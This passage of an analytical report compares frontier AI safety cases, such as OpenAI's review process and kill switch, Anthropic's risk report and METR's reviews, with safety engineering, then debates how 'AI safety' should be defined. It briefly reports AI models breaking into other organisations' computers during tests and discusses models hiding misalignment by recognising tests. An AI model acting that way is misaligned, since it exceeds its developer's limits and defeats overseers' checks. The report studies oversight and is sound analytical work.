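The process answers several of the York objections. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a case must cover the model's alignment training, its containment and the monitoring of its behaviour. A colleague outside the group that wrote the case then looks for weaknesses in it and estimates the risk separately in a "dissent report", and the training team has to respond. The senior reviewers include a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run. The run's leader answers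 for the safety case in performance reviews. If someone finds a new weakness that could invalidate a case, OpenAI plans to pause every run that depends on that case.

In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended this to later stages of a model's development and use. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. OpenAI may stop training or withhold a model if the evidence is insufficient, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The company relies mainly on containment and monitoring during research because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. After release, it relies more on alignment and on safeguards against misuse.

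One of the new protections looks much like a safety function. Staff can order a research job to stop, and a central system called Control Room cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds. The cut-off does not depend on how researchers wrote their programs. If Control Room becomes unavailable, output also stops, much as a spring closes a shutdown valve when the power fails.

An engineer would also ask how often the stop may fail. By the 3/n rule, 300 trials without a failure would show with 95 percent confidence that it fails in fewer than one of 100 demands. These trials would be easy to add to the case, but it would be much harder to show that the monitors detect dangerous behaviour in time for anyone to order the stop.

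By engineering standards, this is a serious process with a weak point at the end, because the person who writes the dissent report and the senior reviewers all work for the company that wants to train the model. A safety committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation oversees the decisions, and auditors are supposed to get enough access to check the cases, but neither is a regulator. The process can make careful arguments more likely, but outsiders need to see the evidence in a particular case to judge whether it is convincing.

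### Anthropic's risk report and METR's reviews

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which are closer to what Greenblatt proposed. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless contains something like a safety case. The misalignment section has eight main claims, several with sub-claims, and a list of limitations. Anthropic also used the report to justify a decision. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report.

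Most of the claims fit the scheme of Clymer and colleagues. Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong covert abilities (an inability argument), that hidden, severe misalignment affecting most of a model's behaviour is very unlikely (a trustworthiness argument), and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm (a control argument). Its further claim, that it has considered the right threats, corresponds to the completeness of a hazard analysis.

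The claim about hidden misalignment rests on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how the current models were trained, and tests of their alignment. Their combined strength depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose the chance of hidden misalignment starts at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, and each kind of evidence divides the odds by three. If all four are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 324, or about 0.3 percent. If they all depend on tests that a misaligned model could recognise, together they count for little more than one, and the chance falls only to about 8 percent. Anthropic lists this awareness of tests as a limitation. Experience with earlier models, like the Nimrod's 30 years of flying, is also weak evidence about a danger that appears only when conditions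 change.

Claude reviewed the risk assessment. This is harmless if Anthropic uses the review only to find mistakes. If Anthropic counted Claude's approval as evidence of safety, it would be relying on the weakest form of deference, because Claude belongs to the same family as the models under review.

METR, an independent organisation that tests frontier models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version of the report also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

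The reviewers agreed with Anthropic mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. A safety engineer would regard a case that relies on this inability argument as temporary, since the argument gets weaker as models become more capable.

The date may be close in one area. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have "saturated", meaning models do too well for the tests to measure how capable they are. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An earlier METR review (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support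 its claim of very low risk from automated research.

Anthropic revises its conclusions when the evidence changes, as engineers require of any safety case. In August it raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological dangers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The disclosure is to its credit, but during that time its safety argument relied on a protection that was not fully working. Routine tests of the classifiers in service could have revealed the gap sooner, as yearly tests reveal a stuck valve.

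METR's work is a real but limited check. The October review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, so the reviewers were able to publish an unwelcome conclusion. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers advance faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but readers then have to trust METR's judgement.

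*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues against trusting METR too far. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR's critical reviews are evidence that these ties have not silenced it. Amodei has promised outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, which should make their reviews better informed. But METR cannot block a model the way a nuclear inspector can keep a reactor shut after finding its safety case inadequate.

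## Whether one name should cover both fields

Frontier AI companies now write safety cases, as nuclear operators do, but borrowing a method does not settle whether the two work in the same field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that the question matters because a field's boundaries affect what its researchers read, how others judge their work, and which of them governments consult.

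### Three conceptions of AI safety

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three ways of defining AI safety. The broadest is the "Safety Conception", under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI. Under the "Catastrophic Conception", the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems. Under the "Engineering Conception", AI safety is a branch of safety engineering and includes only projects that use that discipline's methods.

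Some writers favour the broadest definition, and think that many researchers accept it in words but not in practice. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for example, defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences of AI, then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risk. Research on bias, privacy and misinformation also aims to prevent harm from AI, but safety researchers often treat it as marginal.

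Four cases show how the definitions differ. The first is a brake controller that uses a neural network to detect pedestrians, and the second is a hiring tool that unfairly gives women lower scores. The third is the theory of power-seeking, which is that a capable AI might try to acquire more money and computing power whatever its goal, because they make almost any goal easier to reach. The fourth is a compute licence, which is a government's permission to train a model with more than a set amount of computing.

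| Work | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the brake controller miss fewer pedestrians | Included | Excluded | Included |
| Removing the bias from the hiring tool | Included | Excluded | Included only if the team uses engineering methods |
| Developing the theory of power-seeking | Included | Included | Excluded, according to Harding and Kirk-Giannini |
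| Designing the compute licence | Included | Included | Excluded, according to Harding and Kirk-Giannini |

The broadest definition includes all four, but it still excludes a lot. Removing the hiring tool's bias counts as AI safety because it prevents harm, but compensating a woman the tool has already rejected is mainly a matter of justice. Whether an employer may leave hiring decisions to a machine at all is a question about legitimate power, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not think such questions fit naturally into the language of harm reduction.

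Engineers may find this definition odd when it is applied to the brake controller. An engineer who studies the neural network is doing AI safety, while a colleague who studies the hydraulic pump is not, even though a late detection and a weak pump can cause a crash together. A safety engineer would analyze both together. This doesn't refute the definition, because the same work can belong to two fields, but the distinction is of little use to anyone certifying the car.

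### The case against the Engineering Conception

Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not try to discover what "AI safety" already means. They ask which concept would be best to have, a method that philosophers call conceptual engineering. They want the concept to explain what the field's central projects have in common, and to help reduce harm from AI. Their argument against the Engineering Conception has four premises:

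1. If AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, a project must use engineering methods to belong to it. If the aim of preventing harm were enough, the Engineering Conception would be the same as the Safety Conception.
2. Some central projects in AI safety, such as the theory of power-seeking, do not use those methods.
3. A concept that excludes central projects fails to explain what the field's projects have in common.
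4. Funders and governments tend to neglect work outside a field's boundaries, so excluding useful projects leaves more harm unprevented.

They conclude that the Engineering Conception serves both purposes worse than the Safety Conception does.

The first premise is a fair criticism of anyone who counts work as AI safety only if it uses engineering methods, but it is unclear how many people do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that some writers only want AI developers to learn from safety engineering. Their main example of the stronger view is a 2023 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, but it proposes an approach "inspired by" system safety, wording that is compatible with the weaker view.

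The second premise holds only if engineering methods are fairly narrow. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe safety engineering as identifying hazards, analysing risks and managing them, and they count research on badly specified rewards as hazard identification. Excluding the theory of power-seeking seems arbitrary, since it explains why a badly specified reward could be dangerous. An engineer could accept the theory as a suggested hazard and still reject it as an estimate of risk, because it gives no probability for any particular system.

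The compute licence fits safety engineering even better. In Leveson's STAMP, a regulator is a controller and a licence is one of its control actions. Nuclear operators also need licences, and people still regard reactor safety as engineering. The premise is more convincing for philosophical work on whose values an AI should follow, since engineers cannot answer that question with a hazard analysis.

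The third premise depends on who lists the central projects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini start from a field that includes alignment theory, tests for dangerous capabilities and AI governance, so a definition based on engineering looks too narrow. If they had started from the work of certifying warehouse robots, the Engineering Conception would have explained very well what the central projects share, and the theory of power-seeking would have looked like the outlier.

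They support the fourth premise by comparing three imaginary research communities. In the first, funders choose projects purely by how much harm they expect each to prevent. Funders in the second do the same but consider only catastrophic risks, and those in the third consider only engineering projects. The first community does best almost by definition, because it can choose any project the others can, as well as those they exclude.

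Real funders do not have that kind of knowledge, and a broader name would not give it to them. Suppose one panel has to rank a test track for pedestrian detectors, an audit of hiring software and a theory of deceptive models. Its members may be unable to compare the three and could favour whichever they understand best. Separate panels would judge each proposal more competently. Somebody would still have to divide the money between the panels, though, and at that level Harding and Kirk-Giannini have a good point, because a government that listened to only one panel would divide it badly.

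### The case against the Catastrophic Conception

Their argument against a field devoted to catastrophe is stronger, because it relies on how researchers work. Most technical research on AI safety uses existing models, and many of its methods are the same for small and large harms. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained such material. A researcher who learns to remove one kind of answer may also learn how to remove the other.

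If AI safety is defined by future catastrophes, researchers also have to claim that their results will carry over to future models, which their experiments may not support. Two teams could run the same experiment on a present-day model, and only the team that made this claim would count as doing AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that this rewards people for already sharing the field's assumptions.

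One worry is that a broader field would neglect catastrophic risk. They reply that work on that risk would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented the most harm. They suspect it would not, but they give no estimates to support this, even though the field's priorities would largely depend on it in practice. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 5 percent would accept their definition and still give most of the money to the same projects as before.

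### Continuity with older engineering

Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh also want a broad field, but they argue from its history. Their systematic literature review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), treats AI safety as an extension of older work on the safety of technology. According to Fearnley and Habli's *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh complain that attention to existential risk has perhaps overshadowed "decades of engineering and technical progress" on robust and reliable AI.

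In a systematic review, researchers set their search procedure in advance, so they cannot simply pick papers that suit their argument. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew on software engineers' guidelines for such reviews and for "snowballing", which means following the references from one paper to the next. They cite studies of aviation and hospital safety as well as papers on aligning AI.

Such a review can show that much AI safety research is unrelated to extinction. It is less reliable for estimating how much of the field does concern extinction, because researchers on catastrophic risk publish many of their ideas on websites such as the Alignment Forum, which a search of academic databases would miss. Continuity also does not require shared methods, so on this view the theory of power-seeking can belong to the field even if no engineer would recognise it as engineering.

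### Whether the term has stretched too far

Laura Fearnley and Ibrahim Habli of the University of York ask how the meaning of "safety" has changed, using the idea of "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam. Haslam observed in 2016 that concepts related to harm tend to broaden over time. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant intentional and repeated aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. The term later expanded to include milder acts, such as unrepeated ones, which Haslam calls vertical creep, and new settings, such as offices and the internet, which he calls horizontal creep.

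Fearnley and Habli take the engineers' definition of safety as their baseline, with harm limited to health, property and the environment. They then find both kinds of creep in discussions of AI:

| Direction | What "safety" has come to include | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | Systemic injustice | Hiring software that disadvantages people of one race or gender |
| Horizontal | Existential risk | A superintelligent AI that takes control of infrastructure or weapons |
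| Vertical | Milder psychological harm | A chatbot that makes a user anxious, or a feed that encourages compulsive use |

The hiring tool is their clearest case. A rejected applicant may lose income and suffer discrimination, but the tool has not injured her or damaged her property or the environment. Her losses would not normally count as harm under Guide 51, but they do under Leveson's wider definition, so engineers themselves disagree about whether "safety" needs a broader meaning to cover them.

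Existential risk fits the scheme less well. Extinction would be new in its scale and in the kind of evidence involved, but it would not be a new type of harm, because it would kill everyone and death has always counted as harm to health. Fearnley and Habli have a better case when they point out that existential risk can also mean humanity surviving but losing control of its future. A person in that position might be healthy and own a house, so the baseline definition would not cover the loss.

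Some of the vertical creep is also older than chatbots, as the 2014 wording of Guide 51 shows. Fearnley and Habli accept that engineers already count severe psychological injury. But some researchers now set a lower threshold and also count effects on everyday emotional wellbeing. Fearnley and Habli cite a study in which more than 34 percent of participants who regularly talked to character-based chatbots got worse mentally.

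The evidence for creep consists mainly of quotations from researchers, governments and campaigners. Fearnley and Habli do not measure how often people used the term in each sense over time. Their baseline also comes from safety engineering in general, while their later examples come from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that the catastrophic meaning is as old as the phrase "AI safety". If they are right, two groups used the same words from the start and became aware of the clash as AI grew more important, so existential risk did not creep into an engineering term.

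### Benefits and costs of a broad term

Fearnley and Habli expect the expansion to encourage risk assessments that look beyond the technical parts of a system. They also think it could improve safety cases, because authors could no longer assume that "safe" means free from physical danger and would have to state which harms they considered and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the expansion is good or bad overall.

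The philosopher John Tasioulas complained after the UK's 2023 AI summit that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to asking the US workplace safety agency to prevent discrimination and retrain people who lose their jobs. The comparison is effective because discrimination at work matters, but preventing it is the job of a different agency with different powers and experts.

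A broad term can also help companies mislead people. Fearnley and Habli cite research on "safetywashing", in which developers present general improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety. If accuracy, fairness and politeness all count as safety, almost any better model can be called safer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini raise the same worry about a narrow term, since a company that equates safety with future catastrophe can talk about safety while resisting rules on present harms.

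Both worries are reasonable, so the danger of safetywashing does not favour either a broad or a narrow name. Requiring every safety claim to state the harm, the use and the evidence is a better protection. A buyer learns almost nothing from "this model is safer", but somebody can check a claim such as "this version gives fewer dangerous answers to suicidal users in conversations of 500 messages".

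### A separate name for existential safety

Another solution would be to leave "AI safety" to the engineers, or to everyone, and use a different name for work on the most extreme risks. Some researchers already write "AGI safety", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means an AI that can do most of what people can. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, used that name in 2020 for research motivated by the fear that AI will become more capable than people and pursue goals that conflict with theirs.

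If the two fields had separate names, a hospital that advertised for an "AI safety engineer" would get fewer applications from people who study superintelligence, and readers of a government report would know which danger it was about. Engineers could also work on safe AI without seeming to endorse predictions of extinction. Fearnley and Habli report that some researchers dislike the association between AI safety and movements such as effective altruism, a complaint that is partly about the shared name.

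But people have not kept the names apart. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that the AI researcher Samuel Bowman used "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably in a 2022 guide to the field. They would reject a separate field under any name, because the causes of small and catastrophic harms overlap so much.

The incidents of 2026 illustrate a problem with defining a field by the severity of harm. When models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests, the damage was far from existential. But researchers on existential risk worry about exactly this behaviour, in which an AI acts outside the limits its developer set. If their field covered only extreme harms, they would have had to ignore some of their best evidence or include the incidents because of their cause. Naming a field after a cause, such as loss of control, would avoid this problem better than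 naming it after how bad the outcome might be.

### What the conferences show

If the two communities were merging, papers on frontier models should be appearing at the engineers' conferences. One of the oldest is SafeComp, the International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security. A committee of European specialists in industrial computing established it in 1979, and it first met in Stuttgart, according to *SafeComp 2025*, an announcement from KTH, the Swedish university that hosted the 2025 conference. About 200 people from more than 20 countries attended that year, split evenly between universities and industry.

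WAISE, one of several workshops on SafeComp's opening day, is devoted to AI safety engineering and reached its ninth edition in 2026. The counts below come from the titles in *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security* (2025), the volume of workshop papers edited by Törngren, Gallina and colleagues (2025), and SafeComp's *Conference Scientific Program* (2026).

| Programme | Papers | Titles naming language models, generative AI, foundation models or general-purpose AI | Titles naming frontier or catastrophic risk |
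|---|---|---|---|
| SafeComp 2025, main conference | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| WAISE 2025 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| SafeComp 2026, main conference | 23 | 2 | 0 |
| SafeComp 2026, position papers | 30 | 3 | 0 |

Only ten of the 77 titles name this kind of AI. Judging by the titles, six of those papers are about using it as a tool, for example to help draw fault trees or extract requirements from safety standards. The other four treat the model itself as something that could go wrong. They include a WAISE paper on protecting language models against jailbreaks and a 2026 paper on hidden failure conditions in systems built on foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses).

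Judging by their titles, the papers in the programmes are mostly about cars, drones, medical devices and factory equipment. Titles are a crude measure, since a paper on safety cases may discuss language models without naming them there. The 2026 keynotes were about quantum computers, the safety of robots and other physical AI, and high-performance hardware. KTH's *The 44th International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security* (2025), a set of slides from the organisers, shows a similar range, although it also lists a panel on AI and the law that included Habli.

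Senior engineers seem to have moved faster than the programmes. McDermid gave a keynote on the challenges that frontier AI poses for the safety community at the 2025 annual symposium of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network (University of York, *CfAA team brings fresh perspectives to Safety Critical Systems Symposium*, 2025). Koopman and Simon Burton of York were among the keynote speakers in 2026 (Safety-Critical Systems Club, *Safety-Critical Systems Symposium 2026*, 2026).

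New meetings may bring in other people, but they are still small. The first international workshop on AI Safety and Security accepted seven of 18 submissions in 2026 (Li, 2026, *Co-Chair (TPC Chair)'s Report*). So far, AI companies have adopted engineering methods such as the safety case more readily than safety engineers have taken up the problems of frontier AI. The engineers' main conference still has few papers on the models those companies make.

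### Two kinds of safety in one law

The European Union's AI Act covers both fields, with separate rules for each. One set of rules applies to AI that serves as a safety component of a product, such as a controller that stops a lift from falling. Such a component is close to a safety function in IEC 61508. Another set applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that they could cause large-scale harm to public health, security or society. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

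The Act treats the four earlier cases differently. A lift's brake controller is a safety component, but a car's falls mainly under separate vehicle laws. The hiring tool is high-risk because the Act lists recruitment among its sensitive uses, not because anyone might be injured. The Act does not regulate the theory of power-seeking, which is research, but a developer of a model with systemic risk must assess dangers such as loss of control. A developer that crosses the computing threshold must notify the European Commission and take on extra duties, but does not need a licence to train.

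The parts also apply from different dates. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

| Part of the Act | Example | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | A chatbot that exploits a child's vulnerability | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Models with systemic risk | A frontier model | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
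| Listed high-risk uses | The hiring tool | From 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| AI in regulated products | The lift's brake controller | From 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

Fearnley and Habli cite the ban on manipulation as evidence of vertical creep because the wording they quote, from the Commission's 2021 draft, mentions "physical or psychological harm". The final Act requires "significant harm", which excludes the mildest effects on mood.

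The Act's rules based on the newer meaning of safety therefore took effect first. The Commission can already evaluate a frontier model and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, while the Act's duties for the lift controller are almost two years away. The EU's existing safety law for lifts partly fills the gap, because it applies to the lift whether or not its controller contains AI.
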